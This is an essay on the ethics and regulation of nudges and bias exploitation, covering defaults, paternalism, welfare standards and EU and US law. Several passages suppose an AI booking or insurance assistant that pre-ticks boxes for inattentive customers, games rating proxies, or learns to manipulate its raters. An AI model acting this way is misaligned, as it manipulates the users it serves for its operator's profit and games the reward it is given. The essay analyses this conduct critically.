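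It is hard to measure how easily people can resist an influence. Wertheimer (2013), in *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, doubts whether an influence can be both extremely effective and easy to resist. It could be if most people had no objection to the result, but we can't tell from high uptake alone whether people were content or overpowered. A researcher would have to know what they wanted beforehand. Suppose 1,000 travellers state their preferences and 700 say they don't want insurance. If the insurance box is then ticked by default, it looks easy to resist if 20 of those 700 buy insurance, but not if 200 do. The study with the fake video-streaming site came close to this design, since half its participants had a known goal.

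Even this would measure only how often people failed to resist, while Saghai's standard also concerns how much effort resisting takes. He applies the standard to the average person in the population concerned, which leaves open how many vulnerable people may be unable to resist an acceptable nudge.

De Marco and Douglas challenge the idea that people must be able to notice a nudge to resist it. They imagine a company whose boss has the cafeteria put unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. He doesn't know that anyone arranged the display to influence him, but he seems to have resisted it easily. Someone might object that Jacob had nothing to resist because he felt no temptation. The second character, Liliana, is on a diet and does feel tempted, but she reminds herself of her reasons and walks on, also without knowing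 about the arrangement.

De Marco and Douglas reject the idea that resisting a nudge requires intending to defy it. Resistibility would then lose most of its moral interest, they argue, because a nudge that people could easily ignore would count as irresistible whenever they hadn't noticed it. This seems right, and the advance-directive experiment suggests that people can also know about a nudge without resisting it, since participants who knew about the default still drifted towards it. A traveller who unticks every box out of habit is better protected than one who has read about defaults but is in a hurry.

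### When the architect adapts to each person

These conditions were easier to apply when an architect arranged one cafeteria for everybody. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for systems that use large amounts of data to keep rearranging each person's choices. Such a system adjusts what someone sees in response to their behaviour, sends the data back to the architect, and makes further changes based on patterns across the whole population. Yeung argued that the usual remedy of notice and consent is inadequate for this kind of influence.

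Personalisation weakens Bovens's safeguard. If the assistant ticks the box only for travellers it predicts won't notice, each of them can see a ticked box but can't see that other people's boxes were empty. The watchful person who was supposed to raise the alarm may be shown an empty box, because the system has learned that they always untick it.

Whether the average person can resist a cue also becomes less informative when a system chooses cues for each person. Suppose a site has three cues, and each works on a different tenth of its customers. Each cue looks harmless when tested alone, because 90 per cent of customers can resist it. But a system that knows which cue works on whom can influence 30 per cent of customers while showing nobody more than one cue. The remedy consistent with Saghai's account would be to assess resistibility among the people the system selects for each cue, which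 would require the company to record who saw which cue.

It is uncertain how much personalisation adds in practice. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people online. When it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. In a much larger set of experiments on political persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation made little difference compared with how developers had trained and prompted the model. Both studies tested arguments, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of personalised defaults or room counts.

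A system that knows a person's biases could also help them. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose AI systems that model human biases and use them constructively, for example by showing alternatives to someone about to accept a default. Some of their other suggestions are harder to classify. They ask whether AI systems could learn to frame explanations so that people trust them more, or to place decoys, which are worse options added to make another look better. Extra trust benefits people only if the system deserves it, and the system would use the same model of the user either way.

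### Scoring the insurance box and the pension plan

The conditions give the two defaults these results:

| Condition | Pre-selected insurance | Automatic pension enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| A default was unavoidable | No, the site can demand an answer before payment | Partly, since some recruits will never return the form |
| People can see the default | Yes, while the page is open | Yes, and again on every payslip |
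| People can see why it is there | Not from the page | Only if the employer explains it |
| The architect could defend it openly | With difficulty, if the reason is commission | Yes |
| Refusing is easy | One click, but in a hurry and before paying | Some paperwork, but with years to do it |
| It shapes people's choices | Yes | Yes |

No single condition supports the common view that the pre-ticked box is wrong and automatic pension enrolment is fine. Hausman and Welch would count both as shaping people's choices and would want the designers of both to disclose this. On Hansen and Jespersen's scheme, automatic enrolment seems no more transparent than an opt-out donor register, so an employer that didn't explain it would also be manipulating its staff. Ease of resistance doesn't support the common view either, because unticking a box takes less effort than changing a pension, and many of the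 employees Madrian and Shea studied never moved from the default contribution rate and fund.

The two defaults are judged differently because of how long people have to notice them and how easily the reason for them can be made public. An employee who overlooks the default can discover it next month and change it, whereas the traveller has only until payment. An employer can also announce that it enrols people because many mean to save but never get round to it, and few of them will probably leave as a result. It would be harder for the company that ticked the traveller's box to announce that it did so because customers might not notice.

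Both differences depend on details that the architects control. If the travel company stated its commission beside the box, refunded the insurance in full until the day of travel, and treated every customer alike, its default would meet these conditions about as well as the pension plan does. An employer that buried the opt-out form would do worse. The two defaults would still differ in who gains from them, since the pension contributions at least remain the employee's own money.

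## Exploiting a bias for the person's own good

If the difference between automatic pension enrolment and the pre-ticked insurance box is who gains, then using a bias is acceptable as long as the person is better off. The best evidence for that view comes from a savings plan called Save More Tomorrow.

### Save More Tomorrow

Many American employees say they ought to save more for retirement but don't. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a plan to help them. Employees agree to put part of every future pay rise into their pension until their contributions reach a preset maximum, and they can leave the plan at any time.

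The plan uses three biases. One is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose a worker counts anything in the future at 70 per cent of its value. Giving up 100 dollars today for a retirement benefit worth 130 looks like a bad deal, because the 130 counts as only 91. If the sacrifice is a year away, it counts as 70, which is less than 91, so the same deal looks good. Save More Tomorrow therefore asks people well before the pay rise.

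Loss aversion makes people reluctant to see their pay fall. A worker who earns 40,000 dollars and saves 3.5 per cent has 38,600 left. If the worker gets a 3.5 per cent rise, to 41,400, and starts saving 6.5 per cent, 38,709 is left. The pay cheque has grown a little, so the extra saving doesn't feel like a loss. But if prices have gone up by 2.5 per cent, the pay cheque buys about 2 per cent less than before. Inertia then keeps people in the savings plan, because leaving takes some effort and they put it off.

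The first company to try Save More Tomorrow, a mid-sized manufacturer, brought in a financial adviser in 1998. The adviser recommended a savings rate to each employee and offered the plan to those who were unwilling to raise their contributions immediately. The table gives average contributions as a share of pay.

| Group | Employees | Before | After four pay rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the adviser's recommendation | 79 | 4.4% | 8.8% |
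| Joined Save More Tomorrow | 162 | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Declined both | 45 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Declined to see the adviser | 29 | 6.6% | 6.2% |

People who joined the plan started with the lowest contributions and, 40 months later, had the highest. They had chosen to join, so the comparison can't show how much the plan would raise contributions among people less willing to join.

Many companies have since made such increases the default, with much weaker results. In the 21 American plans that Choi and colleagues examined, 43 per cent of employees accepted the first automatic increase and only 29 per cent accepted the third. At the two companies where they could isolate the effect, automatic increases raised long-run saving by only 0.2 per cent of income, partly because many employees would have raised their contributions anyway. Employees who changed jobs also cashed out 42 per cent of their balances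 on average. Present bias may explain some of these withdrawals, since people who give extra weight to immediate rewards will be tempted to spend the money once they can withdraw it.

### The paternalist argument

Thaler and Sunstein defend plans of this kind as "libertarian paternalism". The plans are paternalist because they steer people towards what should make them better off, and libertarian because people remain free to choose something else. In 2003, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a related standard, "asymmetric paternalism", which favours policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and do very little harm to everybody else.

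Leaving aside administrative costs and lost profits, a policy meets the standard if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the share of people who would make the mistake, B is the policy's benefit to each of them, and C is its cost to each of the others. Suppose a law gives people three days to cancel a new gym membership. If 5 per cent of customers signed up on impulse and save 300 euros each, the average gain per customer is 15 euros. If the delay costs the others 2 euros each, the average cost per customer is 1.90 euros. When C is tiny, a policy can meet the standard even if mistakes are rare, so people who doubt that biases are common could still support it.

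Both kinds of paternalism need a way to tell whether people are better off. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that people should be better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) applies it to invented characters in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on the packets finally get him to quit. Sunstein compares such help to a satellite navigation system, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen.

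Mary's case is harder. Her employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she is content with it. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have been content with that too. Mary would judge herself better off under either default, so the employer can't use her judgement to choose between them. Sunstein concedes that in such cases we would have to investigate people's welfare directly, or find out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

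The economist Robert Sugden doubts that cases like Ted's are common. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden replies that admitting to any issue, however small, is a very low bar, and that Sunstein's question nudged people by beginning with "Many people believe". He would prefer to count how many people use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic buttons" that lock online gamblers out of their accounts. Save More Tomorrow comes close to such a test, and 162 of the 207 employees who turned down an immediate increase in their saving signed up for it.

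### What the planner doesn't know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued in 2009 that paternalists rarely have the knowledge they need. To set a good default for pension contributions, an employer would have to know what each employee would save without bias, how strong the bias is, and what the employee already does to counter it. An employee with a monthly transfer to a savings account, for example, may cancel it when the pension contributions start.

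Biases can also cancel each other out. Suppose a traveller overestimates the risk of falling ill before the trip but usually forgets to buy insurance. If the company corrects only the forgetting, the traveller will buy a policy that isn't worth its price.

Leaving people out of the pension plan is also a default, so Rizzo and Whitman's objection is stronger against precise settings than against the general aim. The designers of Save More Tomorrow acknowledge in Chicago Booth's *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* that about three quarters of automatic plans start people at only 3 per cent of income. Some of those people would have picked a higher rate if forced to choose, so the default can reduce the savings of the people it is supposed to help.

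Some people can lose even when the average person gains. Suppose that 1,000 travellers see a pre-ticked box for insurance that costs 9 euros. The policy is worth 30 euros to 200 of them, who would otherwise have forgotten to buy it, so they gain 21 euros each, or 4,200 in total. The other 800 already have cover through a bank card. Of these, 700 untick the box, and 100 don't notice it and lose 9 euros each, or 900 in total. The average traveller is 3.30 euros better off.

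Asymmetric paternalism is attractive because it is supposed to place little burden on attentive people. Here the attentive travellers lose only a second or two, and the 100 who lose money are just as inattentive as the 200 who gain. The company could have asked everyone a plain yes-or-no question, which might have produced most of the gain without the losses.

### The rational self inside the biased one

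A paternalist might hope to fill these gaps by working out what people would choose if they made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The biases belong to the shell, and economists are supposed to recover the consistent preferences underneath. The paper argues that economists have no psychological account of how the inner agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

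In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who already owned a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference seems to be a mistake, but we can't tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

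Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front. It isn't obvious that SuperReasoner would be different. He can work out the calories and resist any temptation he wants to resist, but neither ability determines how much he should want cake.

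They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made an error, because we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anyone's tastes. Defenders of paternalism can add that they don't need to assume a hidden rational self to justify helping Luke, who says he wants to take his medicine. The objection is strongest in cases like Mary's, where people had no settled preference before someone influenced them.

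Sugden thinks that even asking people afterwards doesn't help much. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he would lose by refusing, and he is content with his decision. Sugden points out that Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis shortly before the operation and wish he had refused. His approval depends on how he last heard the options described, so it can't show which description the doctor should have used.

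### When two frames give opposite choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to assess welfare without looking for hidden preferences. They separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses, such as which option is the default or when the person is asked. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

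Suppose that a traveller makes these choices about cancellation insurance:

| | No policy, or a policy for 9 euros | A policy for 9 euros, or the same one for 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **The dearer option is ticked in advance** | The 9-euro policy | The 9-euro policy |
| **Nothing is ticked** | No policy | The 9-euro policy |

The traveller never pays 12 euros when the same policy is available for 9, so we can say the cheaper one is better for them. We can't say whether they are better off with the 9-euro policy or with none, because the answer changes with the tick. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity. They prove that, under weak assumptions, their ranking has no cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Any finite list of options therefore has at least one with nothing ranked above it, and may have several.

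We could reduce the ambiguity by discarding choices that people made under poor conditions. If the traveller thought that the pre-ticked insurance was compulsory, we could ignore that choice and conclude that they are better off without a policy. But if they also overlooked the offer when nothing was ticked, we would have to discard both choices and would have no evidence of what is better for them. Deciding which choices to discard also requires a view about what counts as an error, which is the question in dispute.

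Save More Tomorrow produces the same kind of conflict. A worker may refuse to save more from today's pay but agree to save more from next year's. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier decision, because the person made it away from temptation, while others would say that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Choices alone can't show which view is right. Better evidence that the plan helps people is that most who joined had just talked to an adviser about saving more, and four fifths were still in it after the fourth pay rise, although inertia must account for some of their staying.

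### Whether a benefit cancels the wrong

Sometimes the person clearly benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Suppose the friend does this by talking her into paying a non-refundable deposit on a flat, because he knows she can't bear to waste money, even money already gone. He has exploited the sunk cost fallacy, and she is safer as a result.

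If the benefit to Tonya removes the wrong, he did nothing objectionable. This is a natural conclusion if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines people's control over their lives, since he helped her carry out her own decision. But it also implies, oddly, that he would have had no moral reason to prefer talking honestly with her, even if that would have kept her away just as reliably.

Most people would probably think that he had such a reason. This suggests that the benefit outweighed the wrong of manipulating her but didn't remove it. He was justified, but he should first have looked for an honest way to help, and he may owe her an explanation. A defender of autonomy can accept this by saying that he briefly interfered with her judgement to protect her long-term independence. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation isn't wrong at all, while in other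 cases there is a wrong that a good enough reason can outweigh.

Others hold that the benefit is irrelevant because manipulation is wrong in how it treats the person. Renzo argues that even someone who manipulates you for the sake of your own goals denies you the freedom to decide whether and how to pursue them. Jeremy Waldron similarly complains that nudges treat people as objects for officials to control. *Misconceptions about nudges* replies that nudges preserve freedom of choice and that many, such as calorie labels, strengthen people's ability to choose. This reply works well for labels but less well for defaults, which seldom teach people anything.

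If benefits could never justify manipulation, an interrogator would be wrong to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which few philosophers accept. It is more plausible that a benefit doesn't affect whether someone has wronged you, but can affect whether they should have acted as they did. This is compatible with the benefit outweighing the wrong, which I think is the best view of Tonya's case.

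Most defenders of the bias criterion already understand it this way. Whoever exploits a bias then has to show that the benefit was large enough and that no more honest method would have achieved it. Save More Tomorrow does well on this test, because the adviser began with a plain recommendation and offered the plan only to people who had turned that recommendation down. Those who joined had also agreed in advance to the later increases, so arguably nobody wronged them. The travel company does badly, because it could have asked people whether they wanted insurance.

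### Assistants that optimise for welfare

Suppose the travel company now rewards its assistant for travellers' welfare instead of bookings. The developers can't measure welfare directly, so they use a proxy, such as travellers' ratings after the trip. Gulati and colleagues, who want AI systems to use people's biases constructively, mention the peak-end rule, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. They ask whether a social media platform could use it to reduce the time people spend there while leaving them more satisfied. The booking assistant could use the same rule to raise its ratings by arranging a free drink on the last evening, without dealing with the noisy room.

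The retirement research shows how much a proxy can overstate a benefit. If Choi and colleagues had judged automatic saving by first-year contributions, and assumed that 85 per cent of people would accept automatic increases, they would have estimated an average gain of 2.6 per cent of income. Their long-run estimate was 0.6 per cent. A savings assistant that learned from first-year contributions would therefore look about four times as helpful as it was. It might also push hardest on the people who responded most, including those who should be paying off expensive debts first.

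The company that pays for the assistant may not want what its users want. Suppose an insurer runs a free health-plan assistant and makes more money from the generous plan. The assistant learns to make that plan the default, and customers like Mary say they are pleased with it, as they would have been with the cheaper one. Their satisfaction is sincere, but the assistant steered them to that plan because it makes the insurer more money. Sunstein recognises this danger and recalls that the defeated hero loves Big Brother at the end of Orwell's *1984*. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would also approve of its influence if asked afterwards.

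A proxy is safer when it is close to something users already want. In the PEARL trial, reported in 2025, Google researchers randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to receive no messages, random messages, messages that followed fixed rules, or messages from a reinforcement-learning system that adapted them to users' responses. The messages used ideas from behavioural science to encourage people to walk more. Users averaged about 5,600 steps a day at the start. After one month, those who received adaptive messages were taking 296 more steps a day than those who received none, and 218 more than those who received random messages. After two months, they were still taking 210 more steps a day than those who received none.

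The researchers included only 7,711 participants in their main analysis and didn't test how much any particular bias contributed. Still, people who wear a step counter usually want to walk more, and a participant who ignored a message lost almost nothing. A savings or insurance assistant can do more harm, because its users commit money and may not discover a mistake for years.

The travel company might defend the ticked box by saying that many travellers regret going without insurance. It could test whether the assistant ticks the box for that reason by setting the assistant's commission to zero, retraining it, and comparing its behaviour before and after. If the assistant stopped ticking the box for travellers who needed cover as much as before, it had not been doing so for their benefit.

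## Legal prohibitions that turn on autonomy, distortion or harm

None of the main rules in the European Union and the United States requires proof that a company exploited a cognitive bias. Most depend on whether a design impaired people's autonomy, distorted the decisions of an average consumer, or did serious harm, and a design that exploits a bias can break one of these rules while complying with another. Exploitation of a bias is also difficult to prove. If a travel company's AI assistant ticks the insurance box for customers, a court can't easily retrain the assistant to find out why, and has to decide from screenshots, sales figures, internal emails and expert testimony whether a customer's bias was at work.

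### Impaired autonomy

Under Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, may not build or run interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that materially interfere in some other way with free and informed decisions. The Act doesn't define manipulation, but a regulator can avoid the philosophers' dispute about it by showing that an interface materially impaired users' ability to make such decisions.

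The regulator doesn't have to prove intention either. Recital 67, an explanatory paragraph quoted in Deceptive Design's *Changes afoot in the European Union*, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". The recital comes closest to the bias criterion in the part reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 67*, which objects to default settings that are very difficult to change and so "unreasonably bias" people's decisions. "Unreasonably" implies that some steering is acceptable, and a box that the traveller can untick in a second is not very difficult to change.

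We have so far learned little from enforcement about manipulation without deception. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros for three breaches of the Act. One breach was selling a blue "verified" checkmark without properly checking who held the account, which is ordinary deception.

Article 25 also has a large gap, since it doesn't apply to practices covered by the EU's data-protection regulation or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. If "covered" means everything the directive regulates, selling insurance to a holidaymaker falls outside Article 25 even when the seller is a platform. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would apply similar wording to all traders, as the EU Internet Law & Policy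 Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

Trzaskowski's *Manipulation by design* lists California's privacy statute among the laws that have adopted the term "dark pattern", which the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010. The statute defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The state must show that the effect was substantial, but not that it worked through a bias. Under the accompanying regulations, the designer's intention is relevant but not decisive, and a business that did not intend the effect may still be liable if it knows about it and leaves the interface unchanged.

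The regulations also require symmetry, meaning that the more private option must not be harder to choose than the less private one. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because visitors to its website needed two steps to refuse advertising cookies and only one to accept them. Officials can count steps without a theory of autonomy, but this method works only for obstacles. They could not use it to decide whether a notice about how many hotel rooms are left impairs anyone's choice.

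The statute concerns personal information, so it wouldn't prevent the company from charging for the insurance. But if the assistant used a similar box to get permission to share the traveller's search history, that permission might be void.

Neither law specifies how much impairment is too much. Jakubek (2026), in a thesis on legal uncertainty in this area, points out that online environments inherently steer the decisions people make in them. A test of autonomy therefore needs a baseline. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, tries to identify the violations of autonomy that EU rules already address and to separate them from acceptable influence. A judge applying Article 25 still has to decide what a free choice would have looked like.

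### Distortion of an average consumer's choice

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive uses a hypothetical average consumer as its baseline. Under its general test, an authority has to show that a practice falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care and good faith that people can expect from an honest trader, and that it materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to. A practice does this if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision about a transaction that they would not have made otherwise. The directive has separate tests for misleading and aggressive practices.

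EU consumer law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A company could argue that such a person reads the page, notices the pre-ticked box and unticks it, so the default effect has no legal relevance. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered the role of biases in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered loan applicants an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. Italy's competition authority considered this practice aggressive and wanted a pause between the two signatures.

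In *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice decided that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but that a risk of bias does not necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour (IPPT, *CJEU*, 2025). Offering two products together was not unfair in all circumstances, so the authority had to show distortion in the particular case. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a cautious update. It separates the claim that a bias is present from the claim that the practice distorts behaviour, much as the bias criterion does. An authority may use the default effect to explain why a pre-ticked box distorts choice, but it still needs grounds to think that the box does so.

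The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, explain that under consumer law a practice need only be capable of affecting the average consumer's decision, so no one has to prove that anyone actually chose differently. The test isn't statistical, and no fixed percentage of customers has to be affected. A judge who took "average" to mean "most people" would have cleared even the aggressive design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, which won over fewer than half of the participants.

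The directive can cover accurate statements. The Commission's guidelines cite a 2013 judgment for the principle that correct information may still mislead if the way it is presented distorts a consumer's decision. An authority could argue that "only 2 rooms left" misleads in this way when the assistant leaves out that forty similar hotels have space. The authority could also require the company to prove that only two rooms were left.

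Price alerts are harder to bring under the directive, because the traveller may check the phone forty times without buying anything. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the directive already prohibits interfaces that exploit behavioural traits to keep people engaged, either as undue influence or under the general test. The Commission's 2021 guidance supports this argument because it treats continuing to browse or scroll as a transactional decision. But the authority would still have to show that the alerts' irregular timing changed how often the average traveller checked, and there is little evidence that it did.

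Personalisation makes the average consumer a less useful standard, just as it weakened the test of whether an average person could resist a nudge. The directive lets authorities consider the average member of a group that the trader targets, but an optimiser may target individuals.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or the exploitation of a bias in either case.

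A true room count would probably not be deceptive unless the FTC could show that the assistant left out something material. The insurance box could be unfair. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, so 100,000 customers who each lose nine euros on useless insurance might be enough. The company would reply that they could have avoided the loss with one click, but that argument is much weaker for customers who had no reason to look for the box than for those who saw it.

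The FTC staff's 2022 report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* describes dark patterns as often taking advantage of cognitive biases, but sorts them by what they do to customers, such as creating false beliefs, hiding important information, causing unauthorised charges or obstructing privacy choices. Its examples of scarcity messages are false ones, such as countdown timers with no real deadline. The staff also advised companies that test their designs to check whether customers understand the terms, as well as whether sales rise. Training an assistant only on completed bookings leaves out the check on understanding.

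The FTC's largest case of this kind concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled about 35 million people without their knowledge. Internal documents frequently mentioned "accidental" sign-ups, and employees had asked for a fix. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that regulators also accused Amazon of burying details about cost and automatic renewal, and of misleadingly labelling the option to decline. According to the complaint, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

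The FTC relied on its general powers and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Act by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a jury trial that was expected to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, with up to $51 for each eligible customer (Fortune, 2025).

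The case settled before the jury decided whether the design was manipulative. It also shows that a regulator may have little need for a theory of manipulation. Customers who did not know they were joining did not give informed consent, whether the cause was a bias, a confusing button or tiredness. The insurance box is a weaker case because it is visible and the price appears in the total.

### Significant harm under the EU's AI Act

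Each Prime customer lost a modest sum, which might not count as the significant harm required by the EU's AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if three conditions are met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

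Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion and significant harm, but the authority doesn't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Loneliness doesn't qualify as such a vulnerability, although the Commission thinks a system that exploits it might fall under point (a).

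National authorities have to establish these conditions and a plausible causal link between them. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 left the wording of points (a) and (b) unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, these new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

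The Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence, but neither ban in the Act mentions cognitive biases. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

The Commission also gives examples in which exploiting a bias is lawful. Security training can send employees fake phishing emails that exploit their biases without their knowledge, because the deception is temporary, teaches them something and does no significant harm. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. An authority can't establish the offence without harm, so the ban doesn't require anyone to justify these uses by showing that the benefit outweighs a wrong, as defenders of the bias criterion would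 usually do.

Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, its cumulative effects, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts or whether it can be reversed. The Commission wants the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case, so affecting many people does not make up for a lack of significant individual harm. This is the main difference from American unfairness law, under which many small losses can add up. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* gives one example of a banned practice, an AI-enabled dark pattern that manipulates people into "substantial financial commitments", which would not include paying nine euros for insurance.

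Selling insurance could still cross the threshold. The Commission warns about systems that exploit some older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary policies, which may cost them their savings. It also describes a children's game that uses AI to personalise unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play. The booking assistant's alerts use a similar method, but a traveller who checks them too often mostly loses time, while the game can damage children's sleep, health and schoolwork.

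The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the harm threshold for these bans is high and partly subjective. The Commission accepts a narrow reading because the bans carry the Act's highest fines. The Commission also reminds companies that consumer law has no such threshold, so a manipulative assistant can be lawful under the AI Act but unlawful under consumer law.

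### When nobody chose the lever

Whether a design breaches Article 25, the California statute or the directive depends mainly on its effects, so it is no defence that an optimiser rather than an employee chose the ticked box. The FTC can also act without proving intent, but to win civil penalties under the subscription statute it must show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that it was breaking the law. Amazon's documents about accidental sign-ups were useful evidence of knowledge. A company whose optimiser chose the design may have no such documents, and might then have to change the page and refund customers without paying a penalty.

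In interpreting the AI Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative", the Commission regards a technique as purposeful if it objectively aims to control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. It accepts that the system itself can have such an aim, although the phrase seems to require someone with a purpose. It cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper for the point that a system may learn manipulation from training data, and adds that a system trained on human feedback may learn to manipulate its raters.

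The Commission's guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm, but they don't define "incidental". Pepp and colleagues' condition would be a workable test. Under it, a room count's effect would be incidental unless the assistant had learned to show the count because it hurried people.

The table applies the three kinds of test to the booking assistant, assuming that everything the assistant displays is true, that its customers are ordinary adults, and that the relevant law applies. The harm column uses the AI Act's threshold.

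| Cue | Is autonomy impaired? | Is the average consumer's choice distorted? | Is there significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only 2 rooms left" | Doubtful, since people can read it and compare hotels | Possibly, if it hides that similar hotels have rooms | No |
| Pre-ticked insurance | Probably, if many buyers would say no when asked | Probably, on the same evidence | No, at nine euros |
| Irregular price alerts | Possibly, if people keep checking after deciding to stop | Possibly, if checking counts as a decision about a transaction | Unlikely |

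Using any of the three cues probably wouldn't breach the AI Act, although each relies on something that psychologists classify as a bias or something close to it. The directive offers the best chance of challenging the room count. An authority wouldn't need any of these tests for the pre-ticked box, because a separate EU rule already entitles consumers to a refund of extra charges incurred that way.

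If the site sending the alerts had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, it would also have to assess and reduce the systemic risks that its service creates. The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) treats these duties as particularly relevant to addictive design. Under these duties, a regulator could ask what the company had done about compulsive checking without first proving that the alerts had impaired a particular decision.

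### Behaviour and changed preferences

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) objects that Article 5 focuses on behaviour and so misses changes in what people want. The paper discusses a draft, but the final text has the same focus. It argues that preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system that learns someone's preferences and adapts to them will also change them. If the system distorts a preference now and the person acts on it much later, the system may escape regulation because nothing visible happened at the time. The paper proposes banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

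A year of price alerts might make the traveller want a weekend away every month. Any harm would lie in that new desire, but an authority would struggle to find a decision that the assistant had impaired, because each booking could be well informed and exactly what the traveller wanted.

The Commission's guidelines partly answer the objection. They count effects on people's opinions and beliefs as a possible impairment, and accept that harm may appear later, as with addiction. The Act's wording can also cover some changed preferences. Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist because of a recommender, now watches videos he would otherwise have avoided, which is a change in behaviour. It is harder to prove that months of recommendations caused the change, that they impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and that the result is significant harm.

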